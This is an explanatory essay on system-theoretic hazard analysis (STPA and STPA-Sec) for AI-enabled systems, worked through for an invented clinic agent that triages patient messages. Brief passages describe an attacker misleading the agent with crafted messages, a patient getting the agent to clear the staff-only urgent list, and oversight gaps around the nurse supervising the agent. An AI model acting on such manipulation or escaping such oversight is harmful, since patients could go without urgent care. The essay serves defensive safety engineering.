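# System-theoretic hazard analysis for AI-enabled systems and software updates

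## Why accidents can happen when no part has failed

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding ways a system could cause harm, so that engineers can design them out or guard against them. Analysts using most older methods look mainly for parts that might break. With STPA, they also look for accidents in which every part works as its designers intended but the combination is dangerous. The method is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed in the early 2000s from accidents involving spacecraft, airliners and chemical plants. Aviation, defence and car companies now use STPA widely, and engineers have begun to apply it to systems that contain AI.

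### Losses, hazards and updates

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system are not willing to accept, such as death, injury, a failed mission or a leaked record. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, explain the difference with a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how near the next city is. The plant's designers can't control either, but they can do something about the release, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that people want to prevent. An aircraft in flight might crash, but nobody wants to prevent flight, so the hazard is instead that two aircraft come closer together than the minimum separation. A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to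 prevent a hazard, such as keeping aircraft at least that far apart.

Losses need not be physical. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) gives the example of a pump that hospital patients use to give themselves painkillers. The listed hazards include an overdose and the disclosure of patient information to unauthorised people. Someone may cause a disclosure deliberately, so a threat model is useful here. A threat model is a structured statement of who might attack a system, what they want and by what routes.

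An AI-enabled system includes people, software and equipment, and at least one of its components is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter in a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, uses the term only for the computer system. The wider sense suits hazard analysis better because people also affect whether a model's suggestion does harm, as when a nurse accepts or rejects it.

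An update is any change to such a system, or to its use, that comes after the analysis. For example, a clinic might use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. The supplier may replace the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The clinic may rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every message. It may also give the model a new tool, such as appointment booking, or a new source of data, such as pharmacy records. Or the clinic may start treating children without changing the software. This last kind of update is easy to overlook because no version number changes, but the National Academies warn that deployed models can behave in unexpected ways when operating conditions change. The usual remedy is retraining, which produces a new version that needs its own evaluation. Some systems go on learning while in service, so they keep changing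 as testers evaluate them.

### Three older methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces how each failure would affect the whole system. *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes the goal as finding out how any single failure can affect a system's function and performance. Engineers there rate each failure by its severity, its likelihood, and how well they could detect or prevent it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives the example of two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of failures, the other amplifier keeps working. Another 5% are short circuits, which stop the whole system, and the handbook assumes the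 remaining 5% do too. Each amplifier therefore has a 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001 chance of stopping the system, so the chance that a single failure stops it is 0.0002. Assuming that every failure stops the system would have given 0.002, ten times as much. NASA has also applied FMEA to software, with failure modes such as garbled data or a value out of limits.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) works in the opposite direction, from one undesired event back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst joins the faults, which can include human errors, with AND and OR gates. For the two amplifiers, the event might be "no output". An OR gate sits beneath it because the output is lost if either amplifier short-circuits or if both go dead. Both going dead requires an AND gate, and if the two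 failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities to get 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million. Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that a tree does not cover every cause of failure, only the faults that bear on the chosen event and that the analyst finds credible.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for ways a plant could depart from what its designers intended. The method grew out of work at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, where in 1963 three people met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a phenol plant. A HAZOP team divides a plant into sections and states the design intent of each. It then applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to flow, pressure, temperature and other parameters to identify deviations such as "less flow" or "more pressure". For each credible deviation, the team looks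 for causes and consequences and checks whether the existing safeguards are enough. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, calls HAZOP a very powerful method because it covers more than a list of broken parts. But the team still defines deviations relative to the design intent, which may itself be wrong.

### A reactor in which everything worked

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson's 2004 paper introducing STAMP, illustrates the problem with an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England, an example taken from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor signalled that a gearbox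 was low on oil, so the computer sounded the alarm and held the controls. By coincidence, it had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, which therefore stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve opened and released the contents into the atmosphere.

The sensor worked correctly and the computer followed its instructions, so more reliable versions of either would not have prevented the release. Each instruction was also reasonable by itself, since it made sense to leave every control unchanged after an unknown fault, and to add catalyst and then increase the cooling. The instructions were dangerous together only if a fault was reported after the catalyst was added but before the cooling was increased.

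Some of the older methods might have found this flaw. An FMEA of the computer probably would not have, because it would list wrong outputs and this output was the specified one. But a fault tree for "reactor overheats" would naturally include "too little cooling water", and a HAZOP team would reach the same point with the words "less flow". From there, a sharp analyst might well have found the rule for faults. In 1981, Vesely and colleagues had already warned that subsystems can show new failure modes once they are joined, that such problems often lie in control systems, and that analysts should avoid splitting a control system into pieces. So when Leveson and Thomas write that methods which break a system into parts cannot identify flaws of this sort, they claim more than the reactor example supports. It is safer to claim that the older procedures do not direct the analyst to examine components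 that are working correctly.

### Safety as a problem of control

STAMP starts from the idea that safety is a property of the whole system. In Leveson's example, engineers can state the reliability of a valve, which is the probability that it will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. They cannot say whether the valve is safe until they know what plant it is in, because a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. Safety is an emergent property, which means it arises only from the way parts interact.

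If safety arises from interactions, someone or something must keep those interactions within bounds. In STAMP, these bounds are the safety constraints, and an accident happens when the system does not enforce them well enough. A broken part is one possible cause. No part broke in the English reactor, but once the computer froze the controls, no one and nothing enforced the constraint that cooling must keep pace with the reaction. STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents occur and gives no procedure for analyzing them. STPA provides one for anticipating accidents, with four steps that lead from losses to the scenarios that could cause them. A related method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), is used to analyze accidents that have already happened.

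The basic unit of the theory is a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a learned model, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. STPA calls the commands control actions. The controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the current state of the process. In a person this is a mental picture, and in ordinary software it is the values of certain variables. A decision rule picks the next command based on the process model. Problems can arise anywhere in the loop. The rule may be wrong, as it was in the reactor, or the process model may no longer match the actual process because feedback is false, late or missing.

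Missing feedback can cause damage that seems to have another cause. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although they were the same parts as in the certified aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly when it brakes to a stop, but the simulator's software left out the dip. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The best repair was to change the software, although stronger pedals or better-trained pilots were the more obvious responses.

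A process model can also start out true and become false. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands while operators were warming it with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. As gas built up, an automatic system closed the outlet as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, and this trapped the gas inside. Leveson concludes from cases like this one that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings.

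Real systems contain many such loops, stacked and overlapping. Air traffic controllers instruct a flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation controls the brakes and engines. An analyst carries out STPA on a diagram of these loops, called the control structure, which shows commands running down and feedback running up. The diagram can extend up to managers and regulators, whose commands are budgets, rules and inspections.

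"Control" therefore has a much looser meaning here than in everyday speech. Leveson and Thomas count interlocks, backup parts and maintenance procedures as control, along with law, insurance and workplace culture. An arrow in the diagram marks a channel through which a command can travel, but the recipient may not follow it. If nearly everything that might have prevented an accident counts as control, then "inadequate control" describes almost any accident, and no accident could prove the theory wrong. In the 2004 paper, Leveson hypothesises that systems theory is a *useful* way to analyse accidents, which only the results of using it can settle.

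Most of the ideas in Leveson's model already existed. Engineers first used systems theory on the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. The sociologist Charles Perrow had coined the term "system accident" for an accident that arises from interactions between components. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had described organisations, from government down to the shop floor, as layers that control one another, but his model described the hazardous process itself as a chain of events. Leveson applied the idea of control to the machinery and the design process as well. Her paper circulated in a working-paper series at MIT and appeared in *Safety Science* in April 2004.

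### Why software and learned models do not fit the count

Counting failures works for parts that wear out. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks and combine that rate with others in a fault tree. Software does not wear out. When a program contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its programmers intended, but they assumed something wrong about the plant around it. Leveson criticizes fault trees that contain a box marked "Software Fails", because a program is a design, and it is hard to say what the failure of a design would be. Duplication, the standard protection against parts that break, also helps less with software. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the extra code that managed the two versions, which was much more complex than the control software itself.

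Testers can measure how often a learned model gives wrong answers, as they can measure how often a valve fails, but the model's error rate depends on the test data as much as on the model. The National Academies point out that such measurements hold in operation only if the training data represent the conditions of use, and that collecting data on every possible scenario is often impractical. If a clinic starts to treat children, its model's error rate may change even though no part has been altered. Multiplying error rates, as with the amplifiers, is also unreliable, because two copies of one model will tend to go wrong on the same inputs. For many tasks, nobody has written down what the right output would be, so it is unclear what "meeting the specification" means.

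Human operators who once ran a process by hand now mostly supervise the automation that runs it. Leveson argues that their errors come more from confusion about the state of the system than from random slips. She predicts that AI in process control will make this confusion worse, which is plausible.

STAMP predates today's learned models, and its concept of a process model, the controller's representation of the process it controls, is harder to apply to them. In an ordinary program, an engineer can often read the process model from the variables. In a learned model, that representation is spread across the weights and the current input, so an analyst cannot simply look it up. The analyst can still see which commands the model can give, what feedback it receives, and who or what can overrule it.

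## The STPA procedure, worked through for an AI agent

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. Analysts often have to return to an earlier step. For example, if they find a dangerous command that leads to none of the listed hazards, the list is probably missing one.

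The example in this section is invented. A clinic for adults runs an agent, meaning a language model that can act through software tools as well as write text. The agent reads messages that patients send through the clinic's website, and it can reply, book an appointment or escalate the message to a nurse. The medical details are simplified and are not clinical guidance.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

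The analyst first asks who has a stake in the system and what they value, then turns each value into a loss. Patients value their health and their privacy, which gives two losses:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers avoidable harm to their health.
- L-2: Someone learns a patient's private information without a right to it.

Next the analyst decides where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. Here that means the agent, the website, the patient records, the calendar and the nurses, which together make up "the service". A patient's illness is outside the boundary. The service has three hazards:

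- H-1: The service leaves a patient waiting for care longer than the patient's condition allows [L-1].
- H-2: The service gives a patient medical advice that is wrong for that patient [L-1].
- H-3: The service shows a patient's information to someone who has no right to see it [L-2].

Each entry names the system, a condition, and (in brackets) the losses that can follow. None names a part or a cause. "The model invents a dose" would be a poor hazard, because an analyst who started there might overlook a correct dose sent to the wrong patient. "The service gives unsafe advice" would also be a poor hazard, because it doesn't specify what makes the advice unsafe. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing at most about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

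The analyst turns a hazard into a safety constraint by inverting the condition. H-1 becomes "the service must get each patient to care within the time their condition allows", and H-3 becomes "the service must not show a patient's information to anyone who has no right to see it". The analyst can also write a constraint for when the hazard has already occurred, such as "if a patient has waited too long, a member of staff must find out and get the patient to care". The clinic will need this constraint because a learned model will sometimes misjudge a message, however well its developers train it. At this stage a constraint should not name a solution, such as a second model that checks every reply, because a better solution may turn up later.

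### Step 2: the control structure

The practice manager is at the top of the clinic's control structure. The manager writes the agent's prompt, assigns the nurses' duties, and receives weekly totals of messages and complaints. The duty nurse, one level down, can take over any conversation from the agent and sees an urgent list of the messages the agent has escalated. The agent, below the nurse, replies to patients, books slots in the calendar, and adds messages to the urgent list or removes them. It receives patients' messages, calendar confirmations, a mark showing whether a nurse has opened an escalated message, and a summary of each patient's record that the clinic's software refreshes every night.

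Escalation is hard to classify as either a control action or feedback. Leveson and Thomas require a controller to have authority over what it controls, not just the ability to trigger a response. When pilots declare an emergency, air traffic controllers have to respond, but the pilots don't control them, so the declaration counts as feedback. By the same reasoning, the agent doesn't control the nurse, but it does control the urgent list, so the example treats escalation as a command to the list. Drawing it as feedback would probably have done the analysis little harm, because analysts look for missing and late feedback in step 4 anyway.

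The analyst can use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. Leveson and Thomas do this for an aircraft's automatic brakes. The brake unit must pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs wheel speeds to tell when the aircraft is skidding. The clinic's agent must escalate urgent messages, so it needs each message and the patient's medical history to judge how urgent the message is. The nurse must step in when the agent gets something wrong, so the nurse has to know what the agent has done. But the urgent list contains only the messages that the agent escalated, so it doesn't show the nurse what the agent did with the others. Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a gap like this, but suppose that the clinic's analyst misses it.

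### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas give a well-formed UCA five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard. In "the agent does not escalate a message when the patient needs care the same day [H-1]", the type is "does not" and the context is "when the patient needs care the same day". The context matters most, because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. It must describe the actual state of affairs, not the controller's model of it. "When the agent wrongly classifies the symptoms as mild" describes a cause, so it belongs in step 4.

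A control action can lead to a hazard in four ways: (1) the controller does not give it, (2) the controller gives it, (3) it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or (4) it stops too soon or lasts too long. The fourth applies only to commands that have a duration. With three control actions, the grid has 12 cells.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
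|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reply | UCA-1: The agent does not send a reply when the patient needs to hear that they should go to hospital [H-1] | UCA-2: The agent sends a reply recommending a medicine when the patient takes another that reacts with it [H-2]. UCA-3: The agent sends a reply containing test results when a relative also reads the patient's account [H-3] | UCA-4: The agent sends advice before the patient has answered its question about allergies [H-2] | Not applicable: a reply is a single event |
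| Book an appointment | UCA-5: The agent does not book an appointment when the patient needs to see a doctor within days [H-1] | UCA-6: The agent books a routine appointment when the patient needs care the same day [H-1] | UCA-7: The agent books an appointment only after other patients have taken every slot that is soon enough [H-1] | Not applicable: a booking is a single event |
| Escalate to a nurse | UCA-8: The agent does not escalate a message when the patient needs care the same day [H-1] | UCA-9: The agent escalates a routine message when urgent ones are already waiting [H-1] | UCA-10: The agent escalates an urgent message more than TBD minutes after it arrives [H-1] | UCA-11: The agent takes a message off the urgent list before a nurse has read it [H-1] |

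The grid yields 11 UCAs. "TBD" means "to be decided", and Leveson and Thomas use it for a figure that the experts still have to set. An existing safeguard is no reason to leave a cell empty. UCA-6 stays in the grid even though a patient who felt worse might telephone the clinic, because STPA is a worst-case method and the patient might not. A team would probably be least likely to think of UCA-9 unprompted, because escalating a message looks like the cautious choice. But if the agent escalates too often, urgent messages wait behind routine ones.

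Cells marked "not applicable" are worth rechecking. Suppose a reply reaches a length limit and loses its last sentence, which was a warning. This belongs under "given", because the reply went out with insufficient content, even though it looks like a command that stopped too soon. When a command carries a setting, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check whether the setting could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. That works well for braking, where the setting is a force. But the setting of a reply is its text, which could be almost anything, so UCA-2 and UCA-3 are only examples of what their cell could contain. The analyst can make the cell more manageable by splitting "send a reply" into narrower commands, such as recommending a medicine, reporting a test result and confirming an appointment, each with its own row.

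The analyst turns each UCA into a constraint by inverting it, as with hazards. UCA-8 becomes "the agent must escalate a message when the patient needs care the same day", and UCA-9 becomes "the agent must not escalate a routine message when urgent ones are already waiting". To meet both constraints every time, the agent would have to never misjudge urgency, which no clinic can count on. So the analyst needs to know how each constraint might fail and what else in the service could compensate for the failure.

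### Context tables

The grid does not specify which contexts to consider. John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, proposed the context table as a more systematic way to find them. The analyst lists the variables that could make a control action safe or unsafe, and the values each can take. Every combination of values becomes a row, so variables with k1, k2, … values give k1 × k2 × … contexts for each control action.

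Four variables seem relevant to the clinic's agent:

- how soon the patient needs care (no hurry, within days, the same day);
- the state of the record summary (current, out of date, missing);
- who reads the patient's account (the patient alone, or a relative as well);
- where the duty nurse is (at the desk, away).

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 contexts for each control action and 108 for all three. The analyst has to judge each context twice, once for giving the command and once for withholding it, which makes 216 judgements before considering timing. Ten variables with three values each would produce 59,049 contexts for a single command.

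In *XSTAMPP 2.0*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a software tool that generates these tables and can shrink them. The analyst specifies which variables each command depends on. Whether the agent should escalate does not depend on who reads the account, which leaves 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 contexts. What it should reply does not depend on where the nurse is, which also leaves 18. A booking depends only on how soon the patient needs care and on who reads the account, since the clinic's calendar sends a reminder that names the reason for the visit. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 contexts, and the total falls from 108 to 42. The analyst can also exclude combinations that cannot occur. If relatives can have access only when the patient has a record, "missing" never occurs with "a relative as well", which removes three rows from the table for replies and leaves 39 in all.

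The reminder reveals a UCA that is missing from the grid. The agent books an appointment when a relative also reads the account, and the reminder discloses the reason for the visit [H-3]. This becomes UCA-12, in the same cell as UCA-6. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar leak in a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends a colleague an explanation that reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved and all three tools work. An analyst who did not know about the clinic's reminders would have told the analysis tool that a booking does not depend on who reads the account, and would have missed UCA-12.

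Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's tool can cut the tables much further with pairwise coverage, a technique from software testing. It keeps only enough rows for every pair of values from two different variables to appear at least once. Nine rows are enough for the clinic's original 36 contexts, but they can contain at most nine of the 18 combinations of urgency, record and nurse. The analyst might therefore never consider the case in which the patient needs care the same day, the record is out of date and the nurse is away. Leaving out variables is safer in one respect, because the analyst has to give a reason for each omission and a colleague can check that reason.

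The tool also flags conflicts, which are contexts where giving the command and withholding it both lead to a hazard. Suppose the patient needs care the same day and the nurse is away. Nobody sees the message whether or not the agent escalates it, because escalating only puts it on a list that nobody is watching. No rule about when to escalate can solve this, so the clinic has to change the design, perhaps by giving the agent a command that telephones an on-call doctor.

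### Step 4: two loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why a UCA would occur, or why a safe control action would not be carried out. Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake is to list single causes, such as "record out of date", instead of telling a connected story. Such a list can hide how several ordinary conditions combine.

Scenario 1 explains UCA-8, in which the agent does not escalate a message although the patient needs care the same day. A hospital doctor prescribes a blood thinner to one of the clinic's patients in the morning. The patient hits their head on a cupboard at lunchtime and writes to the clinic that afternoon about a mild headache. The record summary does not yet list the new medicine because the software only refreshes it that night. The agent therefore treats the patient as low risk and replies with advice to rest. But blood thinners make bleeding inside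 the skull more likely after even a minor knock, so this patient should see a doctor that day [H-1].

Nothing has broken. The software refreshes the summary on schedule, and the reply would suit most patients with that record. The fault is in the agent's process model, which no longer matches the patient. Since the analyst cannot read that process model directly, "the agent takes the patient to be at low risk" is a hypothesis, though a testable one. The analyst can send the same message with and without the blood thinner in the summary and compare what the agent does. Two constraints follow:

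- C-1: The record summary must show when the software last refreshed it [Scenario 1].
- C-2: The agent must ask about blood thinners before it answers a message about a head injury, even if the summary lists none [Scenario 1].

Scenario 2 concerns the nurse. Analysts write UCAs for people in the same form as for software, and one of the nurse's is "the nurse does not take over a conversation when the agent has answered an urgent message with routine advice [H-1]". Call it UCA-13. After the agent has replied to the patient with the headache, the urgent list is empty. The nurse takes this to mean that no patient needs urgent help, which on most days is true. But the list would look the same if the agent had misjudged a message or had stopped running altogether. The nurse has the skill, the time and the authority to step in, but has no information that would prompt it. More training would not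 help. The clinic has to supply the missing feedback:

- C-3: Within TBD minutes, the nurse must receive each message that the agent answered without escalating, together with the agent's reply [Scenario 2].
- C-4: The nurse must be able to tell an empty urgent list from an agent that has stopped running [Scenario 2].

C-3 could itself cause a problem, because if the agent answers 300 messages a day, a nurse who receives all of them may start to skim. The clinic may then decide to send the nurse only the messages that mention certain symptoms, and the analyst should analyze that filter in the same way as the rest of the service.

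The labels in brackets record the links from each constraint back to the loss it guards against, which is called traceability. C-3 leads back to Scenario 2, then to UCA-13, H-1 and L-1. These links are especially useful once the clinic changes the agent. An attacker might also cause UCA-8 with a message written to mislead the agent, and Leveson and Thomas look for such deliberate causes in the same step.

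The clinic could add C-2 to the agent's prompt, but the agent might not always follow it. Doshi and colleagues propose turning such requirements into exact rules and having separate software check them before any tool runs. For their calendar agent, "promptly notify all other attendees" becomes a rule that the agent must send one email to each attendee directly after every change to an event. "Do not include private information" becomes a rule about data flow, under which the software blocks any email that would send an event's details to someone not attending it, unless the user agrees.

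To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described the agent and its tools in Alloy, a language for formal models, and used its analyser to check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the people involved while following the rules. They tested a simplified model rather than a running agent, and the rules work only if every piece of data has the right label. Similar rules could keep the clinic's agent from sending test results to an account that a relative reads. They could not be used to identify urgent messages, so for UCA-8 the clinic still depends on the AI model's judgement and on a nurse who can see what the agent has done.

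Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA. They list the system's stakeholders, define losses in terms of what those stakeholders value, and identify the behaviour that could cause each loss, without first modelling a control structure or making a grid of commands. That may be enough for an agent with three tools, but it gives the analyst no particular reason to ask, for example, what happens if the agent sends an email before the calendar has confirmed the change.

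### The revised scenario step

Some practitioners told Thomas that the search for UCAs worked well but the search for scenarios felt ad hoc. In the original version, an analyst starts from a UCA and works backwards around the control loop, thinking of possible causes. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, replaces this with four classes of scenario, one for each part of the loop. Each class has a template, and the wording varies with the type of UCA, so there are 16 templates in all. These are the four for a command that the controller does not give, filled in for UCA-8:

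| Part of the loop | Template | Filled in for UCA-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The input correctly shows the context, but the controller does not give the command | The message and the record show that the patient needs care the same day, but the agent does not escalate |
| Feedback | The context is real, but the input does not adequately show it | The patient needs care the same day, but the message and the record do not show it |
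| Control path | The controller gives the command, but the process does not receive it | The agent escalates, but the message does not reach the urgent list |
| Controlled process | The process receives the command but does not respond | The message reaches the urgent list, but the list does not bring it to a nurse's attention |

Filling in the templates is nearly mechanical, and the agent's 12 UCAs produce 48 broad scenarios. The analyst then asks why each scenario would happen, considering causes both with and without a failure. Scenario 1 is a detailed version of the feedback row. In the controller row, the agent fails to escalate even though its input contains everything it needs, and the clinic's analyst has not yet considered why that would happen. The manager's prompt might tell the agent to settle as many messages as it can without troubling the nurses, or the patient might have mentioned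 the symptom in the last line of a long complaint about a bill. In the bottom row, the list might sort messages by surname and show only the first ten.

For the controller row, Thomas suggests looking for an answer in the controller's responsibilities, decision rule, process model, interpretation of its inputs, current mode, and other inputs that might override the correct one. For the clinic's agent, the analyst can read the responsibilities in the prompt and inspect the inputs, but has to infer the rest from what the agent does.

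According to Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, the analyst writes broad scenarios, looks for broad solutions, and then refines both with more design detail. Looking for solutions early can save a lot of effort. For example, if the agent checks that each escalated message has appeared on the urgent list, and telephones the nurse when one has not, the clinic may not need to list every reason a message could go missing.

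Thomas illustrates the templates with the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed while landing. When the lander's legs unfolded, sensors in the feet picked up the vibration and sent a brief touchdown signal. The software shut down the engines as specified, about 40 metres above the surface, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. The feedback template leads to the false signal. The controller template leads to another flaw, that the software might cut the engines even when the sensors correctly showed that the lander was in the air. No requirement prohibited the software from cutting the engines without an active touchdown signal. According to Thomas, this omission contributed to the crash, and a safety assessment based on failures had missed it. But Thomas already knew the cause, so the example cannot show whether an analyst would have found the flaw beforehand.

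New projects would provide better evidence. Thomas lists 14 applications since 2016, in nuclear power, space, aviation, cars, communications and software, and reports that in every one the new process found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. Thomas took part in several of them, and many of the rest were MIT theses. The list gives no figures for what the earlier analyses had found, and a second analysis with the old procedure might also have found more scenarios. Thomas acknowledges that the new process has more rules and takes longer to teach. It is unclear whether it also takes longer to carry out. On one project, experts on the system answered the question "why would the controller make this decision?" in less than 15 minutes.

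### How the procedure finds unexpected failures, and where it depends on imagination

STPA can reveal unexpected failures partly because the analyst has to consider every cell and every class of scenario, including the unpromising ones. UCA-9 is in the grid only because the analyst had to say how an escalation could do harm. The other reason is that STPA also covers harm that occurs without any component failing. An engineer doing a failure mode and effects analysis of the urgent list would probably record that the list might be unavailable or show the wrong message. In Scenario 2 the list is available and correct, and the harm comes from what the nurse reasonably concludes from it.

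Leveson and Thomas call the four types of UCA provably complete. This is plausible for the categories themselves, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives has a start and perhaps a duration. But the analyst can still miss a dangerous context within a cell. Similarly, the four classes of scenario cover the whole control loop, but the analyst still has to find the causes within each class.

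The results depend on several choices made by the people doing the analysis. If the clinic had not listed privacy among the losses, H-3, UCA-3 and UCA-12 would all be missing, and later steps probably would not restore them. The control structure can also leave out an important channel. Leveson and Thomas note that it does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire might spread. A software equivalent would be two programs that slow each other down because they share a server.

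Identifying the causes requires the most knowledge. Thomas points out that the answers to "why?" may have to come from experts on the system, and that the analyst's job is to bring them the right questions. Scenario 1 depends on two facts that are not in any template: the clinic refreshes its summaries at night, and blood thinners make a knock on the head more dangerous. A team with no clinician might have written "the patient needs care the same day, but the record does not show it" and stopped there.

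Some analysts now use language models to suggest causes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the deployment of the most advanced AI models, uses a language model to propose loss scenarios for each UCA and a separate copy of it to group them. The paper describes the results as candidates, not a complete list, because help from a model can skew which scenarios people consider.

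## How STPA is combined with threat modelling

The clinic's record summary can be wrong because the software refreshes it only at night, or because someone has deliberately altered it. Either way, the agent may mistake a patient who needs care for one who doesn't, and the harm is the same. STPA-Sec, the form of STPA that also covers deliberate causes, starts from this overlap. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) argue that safety and security engineers have the same task of preventing losses, although there is little evidence that either group has used the other's recent advances.

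### Malice as one more cause

Security analysts often begin with a threat model, but Young and Leveson begin with the losses and then look for whatever in the system's structure would let it reach a state that an attacker could exploit. Designers can't control who attacks the system, and they may never learn whether an incident was deliberate, but they can change the system. Removing one weakness may also stop several attacks, including some that nobody has thought of yet. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) compares this to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. The comparison is somewhat too favourable, because designers who don't know what kinds of attack are possible may choose the wrong defences. Leveson (2020) later proposed a single definition covering both safety and security, and argued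 that security should involve more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

The analyst still lists losses and hazards, draws the control structure and finds UCAs, although papers on STPA-Sec often call hazards "vulnerabilities" and UCAs "insecure control actions". The change comes in step 4, when the analyst looks for deliberate as well as accidental causes of each UCA. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) gives an example from an autonomous boat. In one UCA, a speed command from the shore arrives too late, which could happen because someone has jammed the Wi-Fi connection or because the signal is weak.

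Analysts can also use a list of prompts to identify possible attacks on a control loop, such as tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm or a deliberately congested feedback path. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, relied on false feedback to make the control system's readings look normal while the centrifuges ran at destructive speeds.

Intent still matters when the analyst judges how seriously to take a scenario. The English reactor overheated only because the low-oil signal arrived at the worst possible moment. Engineers might have dismissed that timing as too unlikely to plan for, but an attacker who could fake the signal could also choose when to send it. STPA is a worst-case method, so its users already have to consider such coincidences, which is probably the best reason to think it suits security.

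### Methods that start from the attacker

STRIDE is a widely used list of threats from Microsoft, named after the initials of its six categories. Lee and Madnick (2021), in *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation*, describe its use in classifying attacks on self-driving cars. The analyst goes through the system's components and the data flows between them, and considers which of the six threats could affect each one. For the clinic, the results might include these:

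| STRIDE category | Example at the clinic | Place in the clinic's STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing identity | Someone signs in as a patient and asks for test results | No UCA yet: UCA-3 covers relatives who read the account, but not impostors |
| Tampering with data | Someone deletes a medicine from the record summary | A cause of UCA-2 and UCA-8 |
| Repudiation | A member of staff denies having changed the prompt, and no log shows who did | None |
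| Information disclosure | Someone intercepts messages between the website and the agent | H-3, but no UCA |
| Denial of service | Someone sends thousands of messages, and the agent falls behind | A cause of UCA-10 |
| Elevation of privilege | A patient gets the agent to clear the urgent list, which only staff should be able to do | A cause of UCA-11 |

Tampering, denial of service and elevation of privilege only add causes to UCAs already in the clinic's analysis. Spoofing reveals a missing UCA, which the analyst can add as UCA-14: the agent sends a reply containing a patient's test results when the person writing is not that patient [H-3]. Repudiation leads to none of the clinic's listed losses, so the clinic can either ignore it or add "unable to account for a decision about a patient" to the list. Interception leads to a hazard even though every command is correct, so an analyst who looks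 only for unsafe commands may miss it.

*ASTRIDE* (2025), which presents a tool for automated threat modelling, describes STRIDE as poorly equipped for AI agents and adds a category for attacks specific to them. A test in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, supports this view. The researchers ran an automated STRIDE analysis once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol. All 124 threats it produced matched entries in the researchers' own catalogue, compiled with a method that focuses on agents and their interactions, so STRIDE added nothing to the catalogue. However, a language model judged the matches, and the two analyses shared some definitions, which may have increased the agreement.

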